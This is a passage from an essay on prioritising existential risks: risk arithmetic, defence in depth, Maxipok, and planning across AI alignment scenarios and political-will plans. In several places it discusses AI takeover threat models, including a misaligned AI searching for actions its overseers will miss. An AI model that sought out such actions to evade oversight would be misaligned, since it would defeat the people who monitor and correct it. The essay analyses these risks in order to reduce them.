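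Removing either danger would cut the total risk by 8.8 points, to 14%. Preventing the war would cut it by about 13 points, to 9.75%, although the war doesn't appear on a list of what might end civilisation. An analyst who knew only the two 14% figures and treated the dangers as independent would overestimate both the total risk, at 26%, and the reduction from removing one danger, at 12 points.

One of Moss's readers raised this problem, pointing out that the chance of recovering from a collapse of civilisation affects several risks at once. Moss replied that uncertainties will often be independent, and that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics. That seems hasty where AI could help someone design a pathogen, or where the same governments have to manage both risks. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises dividing the subject into separate areas such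 as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because asking which is biggest makes sense only if they are nearly independent. The war example supports part of that criticism, but it also shows that separate pathways are still useful for the arithmetic, as long as the analyst calculates their probabilities with and without the shared cause.

### When several safeguards have to fail

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience lets some people survive even a global catastrophe and rebuild. To cause extinction, a terrorist's virus would have to get past all three. It would have to be released, spread despite quarantines and vaccines, and then either reach even isolated communities or leave the survivors unable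 to recover.

The probability of extinction from a given danger is therefore the product of three failure chances, each of which assumes that the earlier layers have failed. If prevention fails 50% of the time, response 20% and resilience 10%, the result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%. Halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.5%. The best layer to strengthen first is therefore the one whose failure chance the funder can halve most cheaply, which may not be prevention, even though prevention is the weakest layer here.

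An equal cut in failure chance would even do the most good in the strongest layer. Cutting prevention's failure chance by five percentage points, from 50% to 45%, leaves a 0.9% risk of extinction, while cutting resilience's from 10% to 5% leaves 0.5%. For separate pathways, an equal cut instead does the most good against the largest risk. The results differ because humanity has to escape every pathway but needs only one layer to hold against each.

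A layer that almost always fails may be very hard to improve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. If one caused a catastrophe, it would almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone could do about it at that stage. They recommend looking for asteroids early and securing food supplies instead. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they expect the cheapest improvements in each to run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers. A small budget may run out while the first layer funded is still the best place to spend it.

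Measures can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. And a single event can weaken several layers at once. If a war raised the chance of failure at each of the three layers by half, to 75%, 30% and 15%, the risk of extinction would more than triple, to about 3.4%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted traffic to the airport, and the congestion ruled out the usual precaution of keeping taxiing planes away from planes taking off.

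### Precautions that are worth buying singly but not together

A government's precautions, unlike those of a donor with $10 million, may cost enough to make the whole country poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society may do best to leave out some projects even if every one passes a cost-benefit test.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. Welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are already poor. Averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Society would be willing to pay up to 40% if it could avert only one, so each project looks worthwhile on its own.

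| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing, but averting only one is better still. Once society has paid for the first project, a further sacrifice is more painful, and the most it would pay for the second project falls to 33% of what it has left. Martin and Pindyck sum up the general result as "benefits add, costs multiply".

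A government therefore can't safely start with the worst catastrophe and work down the list. In one example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to avert if society can avert only one, but the best plan overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first. Large numbers of small projects can cause the same problem. If averting each of many identical catastrophes were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should avert about 17 of them and then stop, or fewer if losses hurt the poor even more than the example assumes. A project that costs at least as much as it is worth on its own should still never be part of the plan.

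In this model, the risk of a second catastrophe raises what society would pay to avert the first from 33% to 40%, because poorer people have more need of what remains. Averting the first becomes less valuable in Moss's model, because nobody is left to benefit after an extinction. Governments should therefore treat background risk differently when planning for severe recessions than when planning for extinction.

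### Danger in later centuries

The other risks that could undo the funder's work include risks in the distant future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason than they suppose to think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. He starts from a model that he credits to Ord.

Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the first century, (1 − r)² of surviving the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

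v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth only four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r) ÷ r for the ones after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore f × r × v ÷ r = f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even removing all of it is worth no more than one century.

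Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. The gain is the size of the cut multiplied by v ÷ r, so a cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. As with the 90% and 10% dangers, this is because the people saved by the cut will probably be killed by something else, but here in a later century.

Thorstad shows that some more hopeful assumptions make little difference to this. If value grows by the same amount each century, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is still worth only half the value of the present century. If every century is instead worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth about 0.56 times the value of the present century.

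Surviving the century is worth v ÷ r whichever pathway the funder works on, so B is still better than A. But the argument can change whether she should fund either of them rather than, say, relief of extreme poverty. Thorstad compares lifting several people out of poverty with removing a trillionth of this century's risk, and suggests that helping the poor may do more good. The answer depends heavily on how much risk the money removes. On the invented figures for B, $10 million would still secure about 0.08% of the value of a century of human existence, which would be an extremely good use of the money.

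### Whether the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that risk won't stay high forever. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the present situation unsustainable because humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom. He expects that within the next few centuries people will either learn to protect themselves or lose their future. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls such a period a time of perils.

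Suppose the period lasts N centuries and a much safer era follows. Extra survival this century then leads to the safe era only if humanity also gets through the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries. Ignoring what happens during the dangerous period itself, which adds little, the gain is f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × the value of the safe era. These are Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when that risk is 20%:

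| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low, reducing risk now can be worth many centuries. A high risk today then strengthens the case for acting. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 16v, while removing a tenth of a 2% risk is worth only about 2v.

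A lot depends on whether the danger is temporary, and Thorstad doubts that it is. He thinks the argument that growing wisdom will end the danger lacks detail. Uniting all nations, for example, would give today's largest countries at most twenty times as much reason to reduce global risks, and he thinks the argument would only work with a far bigger change. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's model more seriously. In it, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until risk falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Riley Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that settling other planets wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would offer little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

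In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. In the discussion under Harris's article, a commenter called Larks complained that this argument is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Jeremy Gillen argued that AI aligned with human interests should permanently reduce other existential risks. Wei Dai thought a civilisation with nothing left to invent could build defences against every known threat without fear of surprises, but put the chance that some threat has no workable defence at perhaps 20%. Another commenter, titotal, considered it wishful thinking to expect AI to bring all risk close to zero forever. If AI only halved a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v.

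Thorstad's calculations make it hard to believe both that risk will stay high and that reducing it now has astronomical value. He doubts that wisdom or wealth will end the danger, but this doesn't settle whether it will pass, because he leaves out the argument from AI. That argument could also affect the choice between pathways. If Gillen is right, avoiding AI takeover by building aligned AI would make the world safer in every later century, whereas only avoiding a pandemic might leave it facing the same dangers again.

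## What is gained if a pathway is blocked

The comparison between A and B has assumed that both catastrophes are equally bad and that preventing either would save an equally good future. Without that assumption, equal cuts in probability can differ in worth. What is at stake on a pathway is the difference between two futures:

stakes = value of the future if people prevent the catastrophe − value of the future if it happens

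Suppose the funder scores extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could achieve at 100, and expects a future worth 50 if nothing goes badly wrong. Preventing extinction would gain 50 points. Preventing a permanent dictatorship worth 10 would gain 40, so cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth slightly less than the same cut for extinction. But if the dictatorship would be so cruel that she scores it at −50, preventing it would gain 100 points, twice as much as preventing extinction.

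The future that follows prevention matters as much as the size of the risk reduction. Her $10 million would lower the risk from B about three times as much as it would lower the risk from A. She should still choose A if preventing A would gain more than three times as much as preventing B, perhaps because the same work would also make later centuries safer.

### Preventing a takeover or improving what follows

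William MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that compares how much good extra work would do if advanced AI arrived sooner or later. They distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future:

- Takeover impact = fall in the probability of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
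- Trajectory impact = rise in the value of the future without a takeover × probability of avoiding one

Alignment research mainly has takeover impact. Preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI has trajectory impact, because it improves a future in which humans have kept control of AI. Both formulas assign zero value to a future after an AI takeover.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, and a future without one would be worth 50. The expected value is 0.8 × 50 = 40. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point raises this to 0.81 × 50 = 40.5. Increasing the value of a future without a takeover from 50 to 51 raises it more, to 0.8 × 51 = 40.8. The two would do equal good if the second increased that value by only 0.625, to 50.625.

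At that point both have made the same proportional improvement. Going from 80% to 81% is an increase of 1.25%, and so is going from 50 to 50.625. The break-even point therefore depends on how likely a takeover is and how good the future would otherwise be:

| Chance of avoiding takeover | Value of the future without takeover | Gain from cutting takeover risk by one point | Rise in the future's value that gains as much |
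|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.5 | 5 |

Someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely would need to improve the future by five points to match a one-point cut in takeover risk, while someone who thinks takeover is unlikely but expects humans to use their freedom poorly would need to improve it by only about a fifth of a point.

MacAskill and Taylor each guessed how good a future without a takeover would be, which they simplified to the chance that it would be close to the best possible. Such a future requires that no group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything and that no other catastrophe happens. It also requires that enough people with good values have power, think carefully, and bargain successfully with everyone else. If AI fully automates AI research by 2035, multiplying their estimates for these conditions gives 27% for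 Taylor and about 7% for MacAskill. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values would have power, which are 65% for Taylor and 19.5% for MacAskill.

With MacAskill's 7% and an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, the overall chance of a near-best future is about 5.4%. Eliminating the risk of takeover would add 1.4 points, while doubling the value of the future without a takeover would add 5.4. This difference is a reason to look for ways to improve that future, but it doesn't show that anyone can double its value, or even raise it slightly. Forethought presents the estimates as rough, and MacAskill and Taylor say that repeating the exercise on another day could have changed which arrival date looked best.

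### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, Maxipok, under which anyone acting for the good of the world as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, as does extinction, but a funder who follows the rule gives no weight to turning a fairly good future into a better one.

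MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

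If the future without a world government is worth 100, its expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. With a world government, it is 95. Governments that followed Maxipok would choose the worse option. The world government would be the better choice only if the risk it removed were above 5%. The example also depends on the harm being permanent. If the government collapsed after a few centuries and left no lasting effects, the average loss over a very long future would be tiny, and removing the 1% risk would be worth that loss.

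MacAskill and Assadi think the rule would be justified if a premise they call Dichotomy were true, namely that almost all possible futures are either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing anyone does can produce one in between. The only way to do much good would then be to make the high-value futures more likely. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way.

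One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will improve until it is close to the best possible. On this view, a society that achieved 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind. Great wealth might not help either. People who have satisfied their selfish wants may spend the rest of their money on moral goals, but they could choose mistaken ones, such as building endless temples. Some selfish wants also have no limit. If everyone wants to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

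Another defence is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If 100 billion happy people lived in freedom and peace on an unspoilt Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. If that world is near the limit, perhaps most futures in which humanity survives are too. But the limit would have to be low enough that most of those futures come near it and high enough that the present world doesn't.

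There also seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously instead of clustering near zero. Even a tiny chance of the worst ones could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would be a strange basis for a rule about avoiding extinction.

Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then either find that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. A survey gives this idea a little support: over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, and it is hard to see how evidence about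 human sensations could settle what the best possible future would contain.

They think Dichotomy probably fails even if one of these defences is right. Different groups may control different parts of space. If half of all resources went to groups that used them in the best way and the other half achieved nothing, the future would have about half its possible value. A small change in each group's share would then make a small but lasting difference. They also argue that anyone who is unsure whether futures cluster should expect some in the middle. They admit this is too quick, because if the best futures would be far better in the case where Dichotomy holds, that case could still dominate the calculation.

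Maxipok might be right for a different reason, if everything except an existential catastrophe loses its effect over time. Wars and dictatorships have always ended eventually. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored versions. Settlers of distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the original division of territory could last. They think some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Much of their argument depends on that estimate, and no known institution or border has lasted for anything close to that long.

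### What can be said for the rule

Maxipok is easier to defend as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom offered it. In the example of the world government, everyone knows that the future would lose exactly 5% of its value, but no real government could measure such a loss. A government could at least gather evidence about a 1% risk from biological weapons by studying pathogens, laboratories and terrorist groups. Survivors can also correct many mistakes, whereas extinction is final. And people who disagree about what a good future would be can often agree to prevent a catastrophe.

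The rule can be useful even if Dichotomy isn't exactly true. A funder has good reason to follow the rule if she can find projects that reduce existential risk but none that would reliably improve the futures in which humanity survives. She would be wrong to follow it if she found a project above the break-even point.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest some measures that don't require anyone to know which values are best. Treaties could expire unless countries renewed them, and governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space. This would help later generations correct mistakes, so someone who values survival for that reason should value these measures too. A commenter under Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, raised the more basic problem that nobody knows whether slowing AI development or pressing on with it would reduce the risk more. This makes Maxipok harder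 to apply, but people who try to improve the future in other ways also have to predict the effects of AI policy.

### The 2025 forum debate

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated a similar choice during *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. They voted on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" than to work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organisers asked voters to think about where the next talented person or funder would do the most good.

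"Our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI, so it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed every human and built their own civilisation. Given this definition, one voter in the *Discussion Thread* disagreed with the statement even though he thought risks from AI deserved the most attention. He saw most work on those risks as improving futures in which intelligent life survives. Another voter ignored the definition and agreed, so people with the same priorities could vote on opposite sides. The organiser's round-up, *Best of*, showed the final vote as a picture and did not state the figures in the text.

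Many who agreed with the statement thought the risk of extinction was easier to reduce. They expected political and economic reforms to lose their effect within decades, and didn't trust their own ideas of a good future enough to impose them. One thought most people who tried to improve the long-term future would be too confused to achieve much. Others argued that the danger might be concentrated in the years when new technologies arrive, which would leave plenty of time for improvement later.

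Those who disagreed often thought improving the future was more neglected, since most people already want to avoid extinction while few are considering what should happen after advanced AI arrives. One put the chance that all intelligent life, including AI, would die out this century at about 1%, which limits how much anyone could reduce it. Some saw no value in creating happy people, or feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness. They pointed to factory farming and to the possibility that people would treat digital minds, meaning AI systems with feelings, as they now treat livestock.

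The two kinds of work also overlap. One voter suggested that promoting democracy would serve both aims. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that few projects clearly do one and not the other, so settling the question would change little. He also worried that publicly weighing extinction prevention against other goals would alienate potential allies. His point about overlap is fair for much AI policy, but less so for a stockpile of protective masks, which does far more to keep people alive than to improve how they govern themselves.

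### Three value systems

Some of the disagreement is about whose interests count. A funder who weighs all future lives equally cares most about permanent losses. One focused on preventing suffering cares about how much of it each future would contain. One who counts only people alive now or born soon cares about deaths and other harm within the next few decades.

Whether one counts future lives can greatly change how two risks compare. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that Toby Ord puts existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. AI is about 100 times as large a risk as nuclear war for someone who counts all future lives, but only twice as large for someone who counts only deaths in the catastrophe itself, if each would kill the same number of people.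 The gap narrows because Ord's estimates imply that most full-scale nuclear wars would kill a great many people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

The table shows how each value system would tend to move a pathway relative to the others, before considering probability or cost.

| Pathway | All future lives | Preventing suffering | People alive now or soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Up, because the loss is permanent | Unclear, because humans might cause more suffering than AI would | Down, unless it comes soon and harms many people |
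| Misuse | Up if civilisation might never recover | Up for lasting oppression, down for extinction | Up, because smaller attacks count too |
| Power concentration | Up, because the regime could be permanent | Up, because a cruel regime could be permanent | Down, except for harm in the next few decades |
| Gradual disempowerment | Up if people never regain influence | Up if the new system treats people, animals or digital minds badly | Down, because much of the harm may come later |
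| Engineered pandemic | Up if it could cause extinction | Down for extinction, though illness and grief still count | Up, because it could kill billions soon |
| Nuclear war | Down if survivors would recover | Unclear, because it depends on what survivors would build | Up, because it could kill billions soon |

The suffering-focused ranking is the hardest to work out because it can be unclear whether blocking a pathway would reduce suffering or increase it. On this view, preventing an AI takeover helps only if the humans who stay in control would allow less suffering than the AI systems would have caused. Alignment research could increase suffering if it gave a cruel government more obedient machines. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) proposed a later debate on the closely related question of whether a world where AI goes well for humans would also go well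 for other sentient beings.

One voter in 2025 thought the far future would be bad on average, and therefore that reducing extinction risk made things worse. When another voter asked why he didn't try to increase the risk, he replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Many people who give priority to suffering avoid this problem by working to prevent the worst futures, for example by opposing factory farming or arguing for the protection of digital minds.

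### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley show that even someone who counts only present people has reason to spend a lot on preventing unlikely catastrophes. They use the methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution to assess a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

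The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives in expectation. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life saved, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, well above the cost.

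About 80% of the American years of life saved would go to people already alive, so the package passes the test even if only benefits to them are counted. It costs about $1,200 per American. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

Both reductions are judgements. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With their other cautious assumptions, the package would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. They have better evidence for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than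 the pandemic measures would cost.

The calculation supports spending much more on prevention, but doesn't show which pathway should get the next dollar. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. The benefits of the whole package can exceed its cost even if the benefits of one part don't. Judged separately, the AI measures would have to lower the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points to justify $10 billion, and the pandemic measures by about 0.046 percentage points to justify $300 billion.

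Shulman and Thornley also advise people who care mainly about the distant future to argue for this policy in politics. Voters would reject extreme sacrifices for the sake of people who may never exist, and a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that made those sacrifices. If governments adopted this policy, they would pay for many of the best precautions themselves. A private funder who counts all future lives might then do more good by paying for things that present voters have little reason to want, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

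## Choosing which scenario to plan for

The same conflict can arise within a pathway once the funder has chosen it. Suppose she spends her $10 million on preventing an AI takeover. Alignment may turn out to be easy or hard, and advanced AI may arrive in two years or in twenty. A project that would help a lot in one of these scenarios may achieve nothing in another, and the likeliest scenario may be one where her money makes little difference.

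The rule for comparing pathways works for scenarios too:

weight of a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage within it

Suppose a student has one spare week before an exam. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be easy, a 20% chance that it will be middling and a 10% chance that it will be very hard. If she spends the week practising questions of the difficulty that comes up, her chance of passing will rise from 98% to 99% on an easy exam, from 50% to 60% on a middling one and from 1% to 2% on a very hard one. Multiplying each gain by the probability of that difficulty gives 0.7, 2 and 0.1 percentage points, so she should practise middling questions even though the exam will probably be easy.

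### How hard alignment turns out to be

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument about alignment. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and depends on how far progress in alignment exceeds or falls short of the problem's difficulty. If P is the risk of a takeover, then:

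P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(progress − difficulty))

When progress equals difficulty, the risk is 50%. Each further unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, but the effect on the risk in percentage points depends on where humanity starts. Differentiating the formula shows that the risk falls at a rate of:

e^(progress − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(progress − difficulty))² = P × (1 − P)

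The risk multiplied by the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at even odds. At a risk of 1% or 99%, it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Progress that improves the odds of success by a tenth would cut a 50% risk to 47.6%, but a 1% risk only to 0.91%. At a 1% risk, people will probably succeed without the extra work, and at 99%, they will probably fail even with it.

The funder still has to multiply by the probability of each scenario. Suppose she thinks alignment is probably fairly easy:

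| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Risk of takeover within it | P × (1 − P) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 70% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| Middling | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Very hard | 20% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.002 |

An extra unit of progress would reduce risk the most if the middling scenario were the true one, but the fairly easy scenario has 2.5 times the weight because it is seven times as likely. If the risk in the fairly easy scenario were 1% instead of 10%, its weight would drop to 0.007, less than the middling scenario's. The middling scenario has more weight whenever that risk is below about 3.7%.

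Shlegeris suggests that people who put the overall risk well below 50%, as many prominent alignment researchers do, should plan for scenarios worse than they expect, and those who put it above 50% for better ones. Judging by the table, progress is about 2.8 times as valuable in a scenario with 50% risk as in one with 10% risk, so switching from the 10% scenario to the 50% one is worthwhile only if the 50% scenario is at least 36% as likely as the other.

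The figure of 25 depends on the logistic curve, which Shlegeris offers only as something a person might believe. If the chance of success followed a normal distribution instead, progress would be about 15 times as valuable at a risk of 50% as at a risk of 1%. If difficulty were equally likely to lie anywhere within some range, each unit of progress in that range would remove the same amount of risk. Extra work can't remove much risk where there is little, but how strongly the funder should favour scenarios with middling risk depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured.

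### Crowding and ideas that carry over

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, liked the illustration but doubted that it pointed to 50% in particular. If everyone else were preparing for scenarios with a 50% risk and nobody for those with a 90% risk, he would probably choose the 90% scenarios. In the framework from earlier, P × (1 − P) is 0.09 at a 90% risk, or 36% of its value at 50%. If the two scenarios are equally likely and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does more good in the 90% scenario when that scenario has less than 36% of the other's funding.

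Steinhardt also thought that alignment might be more tractable where the risk is 10% than where it is 50%. The logistic formula measures how much a unit of progress lowers the risk, but the funder also needs to know how much progress a dollar buys. If a dollar buys three times as much progress in the 10% scenario, it lowers the risk more there, even though the curve is flatter.

His third point was that trained researchers, working organisations and many ideas are useful in several scenarios. A project's value is the sum of what it does in all of them. With the probabilities in the table, a project that produces one unit of progress in every scenario scores 0.063 + 0.025 + 0.002 = 0.09. A project that helps only in the middling scenario would have to produce 3.6 units there to match it. Someone who designs a project only for the scenario with the greatest weight may therefore do less good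 than someone who doesn't choose a scenario at all.

People sometimes study a hard scenario because they expect the results to apply to easier ones too. Shlegeris compares this to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually no one is listening, because a method that works under that assumption will also work under easier conditions. Similarly, alignment researchers try to develop methods that would work without government cooperation or tools for seeing inside AI systems, though they don't believe that both will be absent.

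This works only if the hard version has a solution. Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and he is more hopeful that methods based on realistic assumptions will still work as AI systems become much more capable. He thought it was impossible, with the techniques of the time, to make a language model that gives no harmful answers however cleverly someone attacks it, but he still expected researchers to learn something by trying.

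People can work on a bad scenario without predicting it, but some bad outcomes are likely. Shlegeris gives the example of a misaligned AI system searching for an action that its human overseers will miss. The system may well find one even if such actions are extremely rare, so anyone who calls the danger far-fetched underestimates its probability.

### Looking for hope at long odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, uses the same curve to explain why some projects aren't worth trying to save. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Amber has invested in a company that makes drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the company doesn't take security seriously, and Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him. Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would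 be very valuable.

Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, a few tactful tips might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to 47%. Coral thinks Amber would do better to look for a rival project with a more suitable leader, though finding one would also be very hard.

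A pessimist who follows this advice looks for scenarios in which success is still possible, and may start choosing assumptions because they are encouraging. Yudkowsky has warned against basing plans on assumptions that are comforting but improbable. Suppose someone assumes that alignment is easy, that the leading AI company listens to its safety staff and that governments cooperate. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. A project that prevented every takeover in that scenario would lower the total risk by at most 0.8 percentage points. The reduction would probably be far smaller, because people in that scenario might well avoid a takeover without the project.

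In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, prefers to think like a card player who is losing badly but keeps watching for the few cards that could still win the game. He tells people not to rely on comforting but improbable assumptions, but admits that this framing may encourage them to. The arithmetic offers some protection if the planner multiplies by the probability of every assumption the plan needs. A player who needs one particular card can calculate the chance of drawing it, but it is easier to leave out a probability when a plan needs several pieces of luck that nobody has written down.

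*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026) describes trying to follow the rule in ordinary life. Its writer's best guess is a disastrous AI race that he can hardly affect, so he looks for worthwhile things to do in the minority of worlds where it doesn't happen. He explored work on biological risks, to which he gave a probability of only a few percentage points, because he thought he could plausibly affect those few points. He turned out to have less influence over them than he had hoped.

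He also sold shares in OpenAI in 2025, reasoning that if he was still around to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably have become worthless by then, for one reason or another. That decision concerned his own consumption. A funder, however, should give weight to the worlds in which people die whenever her money might have prevented the catastrophe, because preventing it would have saved those people.

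### How much political will there is

Scenarios also differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans for preventing misaligned AI from taking over. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and slow AI development down for years while researchers work on safety. In Plan B, the United States government secures a shorter period for that work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead over competitors to make its systems safer. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support from the leadership. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort.

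Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Based on how likely each plan is and the risk under it, he concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D succeed. He stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

The logistic curve alone would not lead to this conclusion. P × (1 − P) is about 0.19 at a risk of 75% and 0.065 at a risk of 7%, so a unit of progress would remove almost three times as much risk under Plan E as under Plan A. But under Plan E nobody in charge wants to use safety research, so a grant for it may produce almost no usable progress. Under Plan D at least a few people could apply it. Greenblatt therefore recommends working to increase political will if Plan E looks likely.

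Increasing political will changes which scenario happens rather than improving the outcome within one. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* illustrates the difference with a hike. Taking an umbrella helps if it rains, while moving the hike to another day makes rain less likely. By Greenblatt's figures, a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.01 × (75% − 7%) = 0.68 percentage points. A research project would have to be very good to match that, so even someone who thinks Plan A is unlikely may have reason to promote it. But moving even one point may be extremely hard, and the funder would need evidence that a campaign could do it.

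The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a plan in July 2026 also called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list and a positive vision, unlike the group's earlier forecasts. How likely such a plan is therefore matters less than whether anyone could make it more likely.

### How uncertain the date is

The arrival date of advanced AI affects almost every plan, because a project that needs ten years is no use if everything important happens in three. Toby Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of believing in either an early or a late arrival. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very uncertain themselves.

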